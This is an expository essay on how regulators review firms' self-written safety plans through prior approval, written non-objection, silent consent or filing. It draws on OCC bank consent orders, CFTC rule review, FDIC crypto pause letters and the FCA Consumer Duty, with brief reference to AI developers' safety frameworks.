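# Regulatory Non-Objection and the Review of Firms' Internal Safety Policies

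## Why regulators review rules that firms write for themselves

Under regulatory non-objection, a firm writes its own plan or policy, sends it to a regulator, and may act on it if the regulator does not object. In early 2024, for example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees US national banks, ordered City National Bank of Los Angeles to submit a written plan for correcting its failures. The bank could not adopt the plan until the Deputy Comptroller, a senior OCC official, stated in writing that the agency had no supervisory objection. The bank then had to carry out the plan, and its compliance committee had to report progress to the board of directors and the OCC, first within ninety days and then every quarter.

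Regulators use similar procedures for internal safety policies, in which a firm sets its own rules for controlling the risks it creates. Some regulators must approve the policy, while others may let it stand by staying silent. Lawmakers have begun to ask AI developers for such policies too. Letting firms write these rules seems strange at first. When the OCC (2024) fined City National $65 million, it found that the bank had failed to establish effective risk management and internal controls, yet left the bank to draft the remedy.

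### Why officials leave the drafting to the firm

Firms usually know their own operations better than an inspector can. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, compared two kinds of inspection at the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company. Headquarters sent inspectors twice a year, normally three, who arrived unannounced and stayed more than a week. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance warning. A manager at another company tested his laboratory staff by slipping understrength samples into their work to see whether they would report them. No government inspector had the legal power to do this.

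Braithwaite, a criminologist, took these stories from confidential interviews with executives, who had some reason to speak well of their own inspectors, so the contrast may make the companies look better than they were. But he did not conclude that the state should trust them. A company that is better able to police itself may still be unwilling to, and he thought voluntary schemes would commonly fail wherever compliance was expensive.

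Uniform rules also fit individual firms badly. Braithwaite describes a dispute over the floors of Australian meat packing houses. Health officials wanted them washed often, while workplace safety officials wanted them dry because the workers carried knives and other sharp tools. A single rule for every slaughterhouse required the two agencies to agree, and they did not. Letting each slaughterhouse write its own rule would have required less agreement.

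Braithwaite takes a more formal version of this point from the economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser. A firm compares the cost of meeting a standard with the expected cost of ignoring it, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. As the regulator tightens the standard, the cost of meeting it climbs steeply while the cost of ignoring it barely changes. The firms that still comply provide more protection, but more firms stop complying, and past some point total protection falls. That point differs between an old plant and a new one, so a regulator who can demand more of the new plant may get more protection overall than any single standard would give.

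Reviewing firms' own rules can also be faster than writing a general rule. If researchers discover that an industrial chemical causes cancer, a general rule can take years, because every affected industry will contest the draft. Braithwaite proposes that the agency instead tell all companies at once to revise their own rules. The willing ones start following better rules immediately, and the agency argues only with the rest. He adds that the agency need not worry about precedent, since each company's rules are unique. He is probably too optimistic about this, because he also expects companies to copy blocks of rules from one another and imagines a public register of them, where a company whose draft was rejected could look up what the agency accepted from a competitor.

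### Enforced self-regulation

Braithwaite proposed enforced self-regulation as a way to use a firm's knowledge without relying on its goodwill. Under this system, the government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances. The agency checks the draft against minimum standards set by the legislature, hears comments from citizens' groups and other interested parties, and approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. Once the agency has approved the rules, breaking them is an offence.

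The company also does most of the policing. It must set up an independent compliance group, and government inspectors spend most of their effort auditing that group. They also do some direct inspection to check that the group is honest. The agency does not see the group's routine reports, but the group's director must tell the agency if managers overrule the group. Failing to do so is a crime.

Braithwaite found parts of this system in use, but no complete example. American coal mine operators already wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs and submitted them to the Mine Safety and Health Administration for approval. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to sixty days in prison for failing to comply with the approved plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking rules that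 a company had written and the government had ratified.

He discussed the weaknesses of his own model at length in the article and could not answer some of them. Company lawyers would study the draft rules more closely than any official and would slip in provisions whose effect the agency missed. He wrote that "there can be no satisfactory answer" to this, except that companies evade every other kind of rule too. He suspected that simple rules written for one company would be no easier to evade than complex general ones, and left the question to future research.

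Readers of Braithwaite's early drafts worried most about the independence of the compliance group. He conceded that nobody could fully guarantee it, because managers who cannot fire compliance staff can still refuse their travel requests, give them bad offices and make their working lives miserable. He relied on the threat of prosecuting directors who stayed silent, and on his observation that compliance groups in drug companies often won arguments with managers who put profit first.

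He also accepted that officials and companies might strike "cosy local agreements", so some limits, such as the maximum level of coal dust in a mine, had to be national and non-negotiable. Firms too small to support a compliance group would still need ordinary government inspection.

Braithwaite was more hopeful about the burden of reviewing thousands of company rulebooks. Mine safety officials told him that they could approve most plans in a couple of working days, although an unusual plan could take up to thirty. But about ninety percent of the dust control plans were questionnaires that the agency had supplied and the company had filled in. The questionnaires reduced the agency's work but lost much of the benefit of tailoring rules to each company.

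### Management-based regulation

Twenty years later, Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, put the same idea into a wider theory of regulation. They divide what a firm does into planning, acting and producing results. A regulator can prescribe the action (install this filter) or the result (emit no more than this amount), or it can intervene in the planning by requiring the firm to identify its hazards, choose controls, monitor them and correct what goes wrong. They call this last approach management-based regulation. It covers more than Braithwaite's model because the government need not approve the plan and, in some schemes, does not require the firm to follow it.

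Reviewing rules that firms write for themselves arguably makes most sense under two conditions. The first is that results are hard to measure, because otherwise the regulator could set a target. The second is that firms differ from each other or change quickly, because otherwise the regulator could prescribe a technology. Chemical safety meets both conditions because accidents are rare, no test can certify a plant as safe, and plants have little in common.

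Whether firms will plan well is a separate matter, and Coglianese and Lazer model it as two decisions. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost C. Having planned, it learns what carrying out the plan would be worth to it. This value, M, is the firm's gain minus its cost and can be negative. The regulator can attach one expected penalty, P1, to not planning, and another, P2, to planning and then doing nothing. A firm with a finished plan will carry it out if M is greater than −P2, in other words if any loss is smaller than the penalty it expects. What the regulator has to enforce depends on the firm's own incentives:

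| Does planning pay for the firm? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the regulator must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the bottom row is probably the most common. In the row above it, they show by example that a regulator can discourage planning by forcing firms to act on what they find. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, and expects no other benefit. Planning is worth $100,000 to the firm, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected value of planning falls to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not planning.

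A regulator that holds firms to their plans gives them a reason to plan less, or to leave out findings that would be expensive to act on. So it also has to require planning, and to see enough of a firm's reasoning to tell whether the plan follows from it. This incentive seems a stronger reason to review plans than the complaint that firms cut corners, because it affects even firms that would have planned willingly.

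Coglianese and Lazer concede that the review may fail. The regulator relies on the firm's expertise to find hidden hazards, but these are the hazards the firm can most easily conceal. Inspectors cannot tell whether a firm has complied with vague planning requirements, while detailed requirements remove the flexibility that justified the approach. They also admit that where government cannot write a good standard, it may have as much trouble recognising good management. Firms may make only a token effort, and an official who knows less than the firm will not always notice.

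### Supervision

Supervision gives an agency what it needs to judge plans like these: continuing access to the firm's non-public information and discretion over how to act on it. Wills takes this definition from banking in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, which argues for extending the practice to AI companies. Bank supervisors can read internal risk assessments, interview employees at any level and examine a new product before the bank sells it. If something worries them, they can offer informal advice, require a change or begin formal enforcement.

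In remarks reported by the Federalist Society, Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's Vice Chairman for Supervision, said that regulation sets general principles for general aims, while supervision produces "specific effects for specific institutions". Agencies make rules in public, under a statute that governs the procedure, but supervision "happens behind closed doors", as the banking lawyer Tahyar (2019) told a Senate committee. She thought the old compromise between its secrecy and the rule of law had become untenable.

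Supervision also differs from prosecution in that a supervisor can act on a worrying pattern before anyone has broken a rule, whereas a prosecutor has to prove a particular past offence in court. Part of the case for this power rests on what Hirtle and Kovner (2022), in *Bank Supervision*, call soft information. For instance, a supervisor's impression that managers do not understand their own risk reports would be hard to write into a rule or prove in court, but it matters a great deal in judging the bank's plan.

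The same discretion can make decisions arbitrary. Wills lists this among the drawbacks, along with the risk that officials may defer to an industry that could pay them far more. In the longer article behind the essay, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would allow supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim and the aim is important enough to justify the risk of giving officials so much discretion.

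### Who does what at a bank

A bank's board of directors is responsible for the whole bank, adopts its main policies and oversees its executives. The executives, or management, run the bank from day to day and usually draft the policies. Internal audit is a group of employees who check whether the rest of the bank follows its rules. They report to the board so that the managers they check cannot easily silence them.

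An examiner is a government official who inspects banks, and an examiner-in-charge leads the team at a large bank. The examiner-in-charge does not always decide on the bank's plan. At City National, the decision belonged to the Deputy Comptroller, but in another 2024 order the OCC told the bank to submit its plan to the examiner-in-charge for written non-objection.

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The OCC charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the companies that own banks, as well as state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises the state-chartered banks that have not joined.

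Outsiders see little of this work. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York note on its blog, Liberty Street Economics, that many supervisory actions are confidential, as is much of the information behind them. Formal orders and penalties are easier to find, so the public record probably overrepresents cases that went badly.

### Four questions about a policy

People who say that a firm "has a good safety policy" may mean several things, and each needs its own evidence:

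- Is the policy well designed? A reader who knows the firm's risks can judge this from the document and the analysis behind it.
- Has the firm adopted it? The board's decision and the instructions to staff will show this.
- Does the firm carry it out? This takes records, interviews and tests over some period of time.
- Does it reduce the risk? Here someone has to look at results, or at the best available substitute for them, and ask what would have happened without the policy.

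A firm can formally commit to fixing a problem and then fail to fix it. In August 2022 a national bank signed a formal agreement with its regulator, the OCC. By early 2024 the OCC had replaced the agreement with a cease-and-desist order, a binding command to stop unsafe or unlawful practices (OCC, 2024). It did so because of a range of problems, including weak controls against money laundering. The bank had also failed to correct problems with those controls that examiners had already reported. We can't tell from this whether the planned corrections were any good, or how much dirty money moved through the bank in the meantime.

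A firm can also break its policy without causing visible harm. Braithwaite recounts how the car maker Chrysler departed from specifications that it had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency and the agency had accepted. Chrysler argued that its cars still met the federal emission limits, but the court upheld the penalties, ruling that a company must keep to its approved specifications even if it could meet the public standard without them.

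## Choosing between approval, non-objection and silent consent

A regulator's acceptance can bind a firm to its plan, as when Chrysler had to keep to its specifications because the Environmental Protection Agency had accepted them. Regulators can accept a plan in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under prior approval or written non-objection, the firm has to wait. Under silent consent, it may go ahead once a fixed period has run out. If the firm only has to file its plan, it doesn't need an answer.

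The forms also differ in how much the regulator vouches for and in what the firm can challenge:

| Form | Who must act | If the regulator stays silent | What the regulator vouches for | What the firm can challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The regulator, to let the plan start | The firm waits | The merits of the plan | A refusal, usually in court |
| Written non-objection | The regulator, to let the plan start | The firm waits | Only that it found no reason to stop the plan | A refusal, unless the firm has waived its rights |
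| Silent consent | The regulator, to stop the plan | The firm goes ahead | Nothing | An objection |
| Filing only | The firm | The firm goes ahead | Nothing | Nothing, until the regulator takes enforcement action |

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures exchanges, uses three of the four methods for changes to the exchanges' own rules, depending on how important the change is.

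### Prior approval

An exchange that wants to change its rules can usually either ask the CFTC for approval or certify for itself that the change is lawful. *Self-certification of rules*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), removes that choice for some farm contracts. For example, an exchange must get approval before making a material change to a wheat futures contract in a delivery month for which traders still hold open positions. Those traders have already agreed on a price, so a change in the grade of wheat they must deliver could immediately cost them money, and reversing it later might not help them.

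A regulator that approves a plan endorses it. In archived guidance, the CFTC told exchanges that if they certified their own rules, they took on "primary responsibility" for keeping those rules lawful. When the CFTC approves a rule, it arguably takes on some of that responsibility. Officials who may be blamed for a bad approval have a reason to take their time.

A firm can usually contest a refusal in court, but some agencies can return a filing without deciding it. The OCC may do this if the filing is materially deficient or the filers do not answer its questions properly, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC seeks to clarify procedures for approving, denying filings* (2026). The firm then has no decision on the merits to contest. American courts can order an agency to decide a request that it has delayed unreasonably, but such lawsuits are slow.

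### Written non-objection

In June 2024 Summit National Bank, of Hulett, Wyoming, signed the OCC's *Consent Order* over unsafe practices and weak controls against money laundering. The bank had to submit a strategic and capital plan covering at least three years and, like City National, wait for a "prior written determination of no supervisory objection" before adopting it.

Until the OCC had answered and the board had adopted the plan, Summit also needed a separate non-objection to depart significantly from its existing products, markets, size or funding. After that, it needed one to depart significantly from the plan. It had to request any such departure at least sixty days ahead, but the OCC set itself no deadline for answering. Summit needed a non-objection to pay dividends too. If the OCC had not replied, the bank would have had to stay roughly as it was.

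Summit needed the OCC's non-objection before it could appoint a new head of anti-money laundering compliance, but the OCC stated that a non-objection would not be "an approval or endorsement" of the person. It also said it had no duty to finish that review within ninety days. These statements cover only the appointment, but they fit the usual meaning of non-objection, that an official has found no reason to stop something and does not promise that it will work.

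Summit had little room to challenge any of this. By signing, it gave up its right to a hearing and to court review of the order. The order contains no procedure for appealing a refusal to give non-objection. The bank could ask the OCC to extend a deadline or amend the order, but the OCC's answer would be final. A bank that has not waived those rights is in a better legal position, though the same agency will still examine it next year.

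### Silent consent and its clocks

Congress put the burden of acting on the regulator in section 806(e) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which covers payment and clearing firms that officials have designated as important to the whole financial system. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a contract, so that each gets what the contract promises even if the other defaults. The U.S. Code's *Operations of designated financial market utilities* requires such a firm to give its regulator sixty days' notice of any change that could materially affect the risks it presents. The notice must describe the expected effect on those risks and how the firm plans to manage them. If the firm receives no objection within that time, it may make the change.

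The wait can be much longer than sixty days, because the period runs from the day the regulator receives the notice or the day it receives any further information it has requested, whichever is later. Suppose a clearing house gives notice on day 0, the regulator asks for a stress test on day 50, and the clearing house delivers it on day 70. The regulator then has until day 130. If the change raises novel or complex issues, the regulator can extend the deadline by another sixty days, to day 190. Congress did not limit the number of information requests, so a regulator that wants more time can get it by requesting more information.

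The regulator can also let the change start sooner by stating in writing that it does not object, and it can attach conditions. In an emergency, the firm may make the change first and notify the regulator within 24 hours. The regulator can then require the firm to modify or undo it.

The CFTC has a shorter review period for most exchange rules. The exchange files the text with an explanation, reports any substantive objections that it did not accommodate, and certifies that the rule is lawful. The CFTC then has ten business days to review it. Previously, a clearing house only had to get its certification to the CFTC by the close of business on the day before the rule took effect. The eCFR's *Special certification procedures for submission of rules* now requires sixty days' notice of changes that could materially affect risk at systemically important clearing houses.

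If ten days are too few, the CFTC can stay the rule for another ninety days because it raises novel or complex issues, may conflict with the law, or comes with an inadequate explanation. The stay must include thirty days for public comment. The rule then takes effect unless the CFTC objects that it is inconsistent with the law, so an inadequate explanation alone can only delay it.

If an exchange amends its submission, the ten days start again, unless the CFTC asked for the amendment or it only corrects something like a typing error. This seems a better design than section 806(e) in one respect, because CFTC staff gain no extra days by asking for evidence or changes. If they still have doubts on the tenth day, they have to stay the rule openly and give a reason.

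A review clock can also pause and later resume, which lawyers call tolling. This can happen when it is unclear whether a new product falls under the CFTC or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets. Under another section of the eCFR, a request to settle that question suspends the review until there is a final order.

If a rule takes effect because the CFTC stayed silent, the exchange cannot claim that the CFTC endorsed it. The exchange certified the rule, and the CFTC can bring proceedings over a false certification and suspend the rule during them. After an objection, the exchange may submit a revised rule or the same rule with more support, but the objection is presumptive evidence that the exchange cannot truthfully certify the same rule again.

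### Filing only

The CFTC does not review minor changes in advance. Exchanges report typographical corrections, reductions in the minimum price step and certain fee changes in a weekly summary, after the changes take effect. For some matters, such as the dress code on the trading floor, they only have to keep records.

The OCC required only filing for weightier documents in the Summit order. The bank had to adopt new programs for complying with sanctions, checking customers and detecting suspicious transactions within thirty to sixty days, and to send each one to the OCC within ten days of adopting it. The OCC did not explain why it didn't ask to see these programs before the bank adopted them, even though weak controls against money laundering had helped to bring about the order. A plausible reason is speed, since a bank with weak controls stays exposed while it waits for permission to improve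 them. The OCC could still direct changes afterwards.

One weakness of filing is that the firm may get to judge how serious its own change is. In 2008 the Boston Stock Exchange proposed a new exemption from the limits on how many options contracts its traders could hold. According to the Federal Register (2008), the exchange classed the change as "non-controversial", so it took effect as soon as the SEC received it, though the SEC still invited public comments.

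The regulator makes no decision that the firm could appeal or that it would have to defend itself. Recent AI laws mostly use this form for developers' safety frameworks.

### A hard case: banks and crypto

Between 2021 and 2025, three American regulators made banks check with them before entering the crypto business. In 2020 and early 2021, the OCC had told national banks that they could hold cryptocurrency for customers, keep the reserves behind stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value), and use shared digital ledgers for payments. A new acting head then ordered a review of these permissions. The OCC's chief counsel told banks in *Interpretive Letter #1179* (2021) not to start any of these activities until their supervisory office stated in writing that it did not object.

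A bank had to show that it could identify, measure, monitor and control the risks, including hacking, fraud and shortages of cash. It also had to explain in writing which laws applied to its plans. The supervisory office could weigh "any other supervisory considerations" it found relevant. The OCC set no deadline for its answer, but banks already in the business could continue without a non-objection, so any delay affected only newcomers.

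The OCC argued that a bank's activity is not part of the lawful business of banking if that bank cannot carry it out safely. A bank therefore had to prove that its controls were adequate before it started. The OCC also pointed to the growing risks from stablecoins.

The FDIC took a less formal approach. In April 2022 it asked the banks it supervised to report any current or planned crypto activity and promised them timely feedback. By January 2023 it knew of 96 banks that were interested or already involved. Records released by the FDIC (2025) show that it sent "pause letters" to 24 banks, asking them to delay new activities or not expand existing ones while it gathered more information.

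The FDIC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, examined these letters in *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023). The FDIC had not set an expected time for replying to the banks or defined what would end a review. By August 2023, only some of the banks had received the promised feedback. The number is redacted in the public version at the request of FDIC managers.

Critics called all this a disguised ban. Grewal (2025), the chief legal officer of the crypto exchange Coinbase, complained to Congress of pauses with "unspecified timelines for agency review". The Federal Reserve had added its own written non-objection requirement for certain dollar tokens in 2023, and Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2025) concluded that this and its earlier policies amounted to a "de facto prohibition". They also quoted Travis Hill, the FDIC's acting chairman in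 2025, who described repeated requests for information and months of silence, after which "the vast majority of banks simply stopped trying".

A bank still waiting for a reply about its plans has nothing to appeal, because no official has refused it anything. In January 2023 the three agencies jointly declared that banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any class of customer, but that general statement did little to help a bank waiting for an answer about its own plans.

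The regulators did have reasons to worry. The total value of crypto assets fell from $3 trillion in November 2021 to $1.2 trillion in April 2023. The agencies warned that crypto companies might suddenly withdraw their deposits and that losses could spread from one company to another. One company that went bankrupt in 2022 had wrongly told customers for more than a year that the FDIC insured their money.

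The evidence supports the claim that an open-ended pause can work much like a ban, whatever the officials intended. The critics were not impartial, as Coinbase had a commercial interest, the committee's Republicans were attacking a Democratic administration, and Hill was criticising the agency's previous leadership. The inspector general's findings deserve more weight, because they date from 2023, before the change of administration, and the FDIC accepted the recommendations that followed. The inspector general found that the FDIC had not set deadlines, but did not find a plan to keep banks out. Some banks would probably have lost interest anyway as prices fell. The committee's case against the OCC is weaker still, resting mostly on the requirement itself and on several stalled applications for trust bank charters.

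Regulators can address open-ended waits without adopting silent consent. The FDIC OIG's *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* recommended that the FDIC set an expected time for responding and describe what completes a review. A bank would still have to wait for an answer, but it would know when the answer was late.

The next administration removed the requirements instead. The OCC announced in its bulletin *Bank Activities* (2025) that it had rescinded Letter 1179, and the FDIC and the Federal Reserve withdrew theirs that spring. The OCC said it wanted to reduce burden, encourage responsible innovation and improve transparency, according to Compliance Cohort's *OCC Reaffirms That Certain Crypto-Asset Activities Are Permissible*. It would still examine these activities as part of its ordinary supervision.

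The OCC published a list of the formal requests only after the requirement had ended, with links to its replies where it had them. The list resembled Braithwaite's public register, but the OCC's *Summary of Interpretive Letter 1179 Requests* warned other banks not to rely on the list because each request was specific to one institution.

### When there are too few reviewers

Regulators may also be slow because they lack staff. For example, a hypothetical agency receives 40 notices a year, and each takes 30 reviewer-days to examine properly. The agency needs 1,200 reviewer-days, but its three reviewers each work 200 days a year, which gives it only 600. It can therefore examine 20 of the 40 notices properly.

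Under silent consent, the 20 notices that the agency cannot review each year take effect unread, whereas under written non-objection they join a backlog. After three years 60 notices are waiting, and if the agency takes them in order, a firm that files then will wait about three years. Prior approval would probably lengthen the backlog faster, because the reviewers must also decide whether each plan is good. If each notice took 40 days, they would finish 15 a year and the backlog would grow by 25 a year.

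Longer review periods do not solve this, because they do not give the agency more reviewers. If the agency keeps restarting the review period by asking new questions, it has in effect replaced silent consent with written non-objection.

Screening helps more. Suppose the reviewers first spend three days on each of the 40 notices, or 120 days in all. They have 480 days left, enough for 16 full reviews. That is four fewer than before, but the agency can review the most worrying notices instead of whichever arrived first. This only works if three days are enough to spot the worrying ones, and a firm with something to hide will try to make its notice look harmless.

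A staff shortage is also easier to see under written non-objection, because firms stuck in a backlog complain to legislators, as the crypto industry did. Under silent consent, a notice can take effect unread, and nobody has much reason to complain until something goes wrong, so the agency could stay understaffed for years.

### Matching the form to the risk

A rough calculation helps in choosing between silent consent and making the firm wait for a written answer. Let *p* be the chance that an unread plan causes harm that a review would have prevented, *H* the cost of that harm, *D* the number of extra days the firm would wait, and *c* the cost of each day. On average, silent consent costs *p* × *H* and waiting costs *D* × *c*.

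In another example with invented numbers, a 1% chance of a $500 million loss has an expected cost of $5 million. A year's wait at $20,000 a day costs $7.3 million, so silent consent is cheaper. If the possible loss is $5 billion, the expected cost rises to $50 million and the firm should wait. Nobody can estimate *p* well for a new kind of activity, so in practice the choice will often have to depend on how severe the harm could be.

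The best argument for requiring a written answer is that the harm could be severe or irreversible. Prior approval makes sense where officials can judge the plan on its merits, as American mine inspectors apparently could with roof supports. Where the firm knows much more than the regulator, non-objection is more honest, because the regulator can't really vouch for the plan. Both need enough reviewers to answer within a reasonable time, and a published deadline would make it harder for the regulator to refuse by delay.

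Silent consent suits frequent changes that the regulator can reverse, such as most changes to exchange rules. It also best protects firms that would lose a lot by waiting. But applicants may overstate that loss. NCRC, an American group that campaigns for fair access to bank lending, opposed a proposal to let many more banks use a faster merger review. It doubted that most merging banks would be ready to operate as one bank 45 days after applying, so a few more weeks of review would do them little harm.

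Filing alone is enough for trivial changes, and it can also be right for serious ones if the firm's present practice is dangerous. Making a bank wait before it holds cryptocurrency prevents a new risk, but making Summit wait to improve its customer checks would have left customers or the firm exposed to an existing risk for longer. A regulator could let firms tighten their controls as soon as they file, but require them to wait for a written answer before loosening them.

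## Setting the trigger, contents and deadline of a submission

Whichever form of review a regulator chooses, it must decide what obliges a firm to submit a plan, what the plan must contain and when it is due. City National Bank's January 2024 consent order (a binding enforcement order that a bank accepts without a hearing) shows how these choices fit together, and its full text is public.

The trigger here was a set of OCC findings about one bank, City National. The agency found unsafe practices in how the bank managed several kinds of risk, as well as violations of the rules on money laundering and on managing customers' investments. It also found that the bank had fallen short of the agency's standards for large banks since 31 December 2020. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

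The order therefore came more than three years after the OCC said the failure began. The OCC may have pressed the bank privately in the meantime. Still, a regulator that waits for findings like these before issuing an order can lose more time than a tight deadline will save.

### The City National timeline

The order took effect on 31 January 2024, when the Deputy Comptroller signed it. The OCC counts calendar days and leaves out the day that starts the count, which gives these dates:

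| When | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2024 | The order took effect, and with it a freeze on significant changes to the business |
| 1 March 2024 (30 days) | The board appointed a compliance committee of at least three people, most of them directors from outside the bank's staff |
| 30 May 2024 (120 days) | The bank submitted its action plan |
| No date | The Deputy Comptroller answered |
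| 90 days after a non-objection | The committee sent its first progress report |
| 30 days after the end of each quarter | The committee sent later progress reports |
| Dates proposed in the action plan | The bank submitted a strategic plan and a risk governance framework, and adopted new policies on money laundering, fair lending and other risks |
| 30 days before any significant deviation from the strategic plan | The bank asked for a non-objection |

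These are the dates the OCC required. The action plan and the OCC's reply do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the bank met those dates.

The OCC set few calendar dates itself and let City National propose most of the others in its action plan, which sets out what a firm will correct, by when and who is responsible. Once the OCC stated that it did not object, the bank had to meet the dates it had proposed. This is sensible, since the bank knew better than the OCC how long replacing a monitoring system would take, but it also gave the bank a reason to propose late dates.

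The OCC set no deadline for its own answer. If it had answered on 30 August 2024, the first progress report would have been due on 28 November. An answer on 30 November would have moved the report to 28 February 2025, almost thirteen months after the order. If the Deputy Comptroller required changes, the bank had to make them and resubmit the plan, but the OCC set no deadline for doing so.

Repairs could continue even if the OCC was slow to answer. The bank had already begun some of them, the committee had to meet at least once a quarter, and examiners could still inspect. But until the OCC answered, it could not hold the bank to the plan's timetable.

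### What the action plan had to contain

The OCC required the action plan to describe the corrective actions needed under each article of the order, give "reasonable and well-supported timelines" for them, and name the people responsible.

Because the bank had to go through the order article by article, an examiner could quickly spot a requirement for which it had listed no action. The actions also have to be specific enough to check. For example, banks use software that flags unusual transactions for staff to review. Raising the software's thresholds reduces the number of transactions flagged, but risks missing more suspicious payments. The OCC required City National to test its thresholds, have them independently validated, get senior approval for any change, report the change to the board and keep a record of it. An examiner could later compare those records with the backlog of transactions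 awaiting review and ask whether the bank had raised a threshold because of the risk or because its staff were overworked.

A bank's reasons for its timeline are useful mainly when it misses the deadline. Suppose a bank says that a new system will take eighteen months because the supplier needs ten and staff training needs eight. If the work is late, the examiner can see which estimate was wrong. If the bank had given only an end date, the examiner would have to accept whatever explanation it gave for the delay.

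When people are named, the examiner knows whom to interview and managers find it harder to blame another department. The committee's progress reports also had to give the status of each action and name whoever was responsible for the unfinished ones, so an examiner could compare each report with the plan and see when a task was reassigned.

The OCC did not ask for a budget in the action plan, although elsewhere in the order it required a staffing program and made the board responsible for providing enough people. Its experience with Citibank suggests that the plan itself should cover money and staff. The OCC issued a consent order against Citibank in 2020 over its data, risk management and internal controls. In 2024 it amended that order to require the bank to prioritize the repairs and put enough resources into them, according to RegReport's *Comptroller terminates six enforcement actions,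 including one against Citibank* (2025). A firm can easily set dates without committing the resources to meet them, and the regulator may not learn that the plan was unrealistic until the dates have passed.

### Changes after the plan is accepted

The OCC also set two levels of review for changes to City National's plans and policies. The bank needed written non-objection before making material changes to the action plan or the risk governance framework, which sets out how much risk the bank will take and who controls it. It also needed non-objection for any update to the strategic plan. It could amend its policies on money laundering controls, customer checks, fair lending, investment management and staffing without prior non-objection, but had to send the OCC the amendments within thirty days of adopting them. The OCC could then direct further changes.

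The OCC probably wanted to review the few documents that shape the whole bank and avoid a queue of small amendments. But it decided which changes had to wait by type of document, regardless of whether they loosened or tightened controls. So City National could loosen its customer checks a month before the examiner heard of it, while a material change that made the risk governance framework stricter had to wait for an answer. Making the bank wait only for changes that loosened its controls would have avoided this, though the bank and the OCC would sometimes disagree about which changes did so.

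The strategic plan raised a similar difficulty, because the bank had to decide for itself whether a deviation was "significant" enough to need a request. The OCC narrowed this discretion by listing examples, such as acquisitions and changes in markets, products or size. It also counted changes that might have a material effect "alone or in the aggregate", so the bank could not avoid review by splitting a large expansion into small steps.

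For some documents, the OCC avoided the problem by adding a calendar trigger. The bank had to review its methods for assessing money laundering and sanctions risk at least every twelve months, and sooner if the risk changed significantly, for instance because the bank was considering a new product. If managers failed to recognise a significant change, they would still have to review the methods within the year.

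### The interim freeze

Like Summit, City National could not depart significantly from its existing business until it had adopted a strategic plan that the OCC did not object to. It could request an exception with thirty days' notice, half of what Summit had to give. Each request had to include an assessment of how the change would affect the bank's risks and profits, and whether its staff, systems and controls were adequate for it.

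The freeze kept a bank with weak controls from taking on much new business while it wrote its plans. It also gave managers who wanted to grow a reason to submit a good strategic plan early, because an accepted plan would replace the freeze with limits they had proposed. But a slow answer from the OCC hurt the bank, and the OCC had no matching reason to hurry.

City National's assets still grew by about 5% in the 27 months after the order. They were $93 billion at the time of the order, according to American Banker's *OCC fines City National $65 million over risk management shortcomings*, and $98 billion on 30 April 2026, according to City National Bank's *Lindsay Dunn Named Head of Personal & Business Banking* (2026). The freeze may have slowed this growth, but so may the losses the bank made when interest rates rose in 2023.

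The Los Angeles Business Journal's *Banking & Finance Quarterly* (2026) reported that by spring 2026 the bank had opened offices in North and South Carolina. The OCC had listed a change of markets as a possible significant deviation. The public cannot tell whether the OCC had accepted a strategic plan that included the Carolinas or agreed to the offices separately, or whether the bank thought the offices too small to be a significant deviation.

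The order was probably still in force in early October 2026. It lasts until the OCC ends it in writing, and the OCC publishes terminations in its monthly announcements. Traders Union's *OCC issues June enforcement actions, ends Bank of America order* lists the banks released in June 2026, and City National is not among them. No announcement of its release in another month has been found, although one could have been missed.

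The bank's parent, Royal Bank of Canada, said in 2025 that the cost of the repairs had started to fall and should keep falling into 2026, according to American Banker's *RBC's City National Bank is back on 'front foot,' CEO says*. That suggests the work was well advanced, but the bank is not in compliance with the order until the OCC has verified that the corrections work and last. Termination of the order would not prove that the bank had finished, because the OCC (2025) also ends orders when the unmet requirements have become outdated or when it has moved them into a new order.

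Kline (2026), in *Texas is on RBC's map to grow its City National Bank unit*, reported in August that City National's parent, Royal Bank of Canada, saw room to grow in Texas and would consider acquisitions. If the order still applies, City National would need the OCC's non-objection for any significant acquisition outside its accepted strategic plan.

### One date for a whole industry

A new rule can also be the trigger, in which case every firm gets the same deadline, whatever its condition. In July 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, published the final rules for its Consumer Duty. The Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. The FCA expected each firm's board to agree a plan for meeting the new rules by the end of October 2022, and to have evidence that it had challenged the plan.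 The rules took effect on 31 July 2023 for products still on sale and a year later for those no longer sold.

Firms had to be able to produce these plans on request but did not have to submit them, as Dechert's *FCA Consumer Duty* explains. After the October date, the FCA requested plans from the larger firms with dedicated supervision teams, around sixty according to Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty View* (2023). It chose these firms because they could affect the most customers, so they were not a representative sample. For smaller firms, it relied on published findings, letters, a survey and some direct contact.

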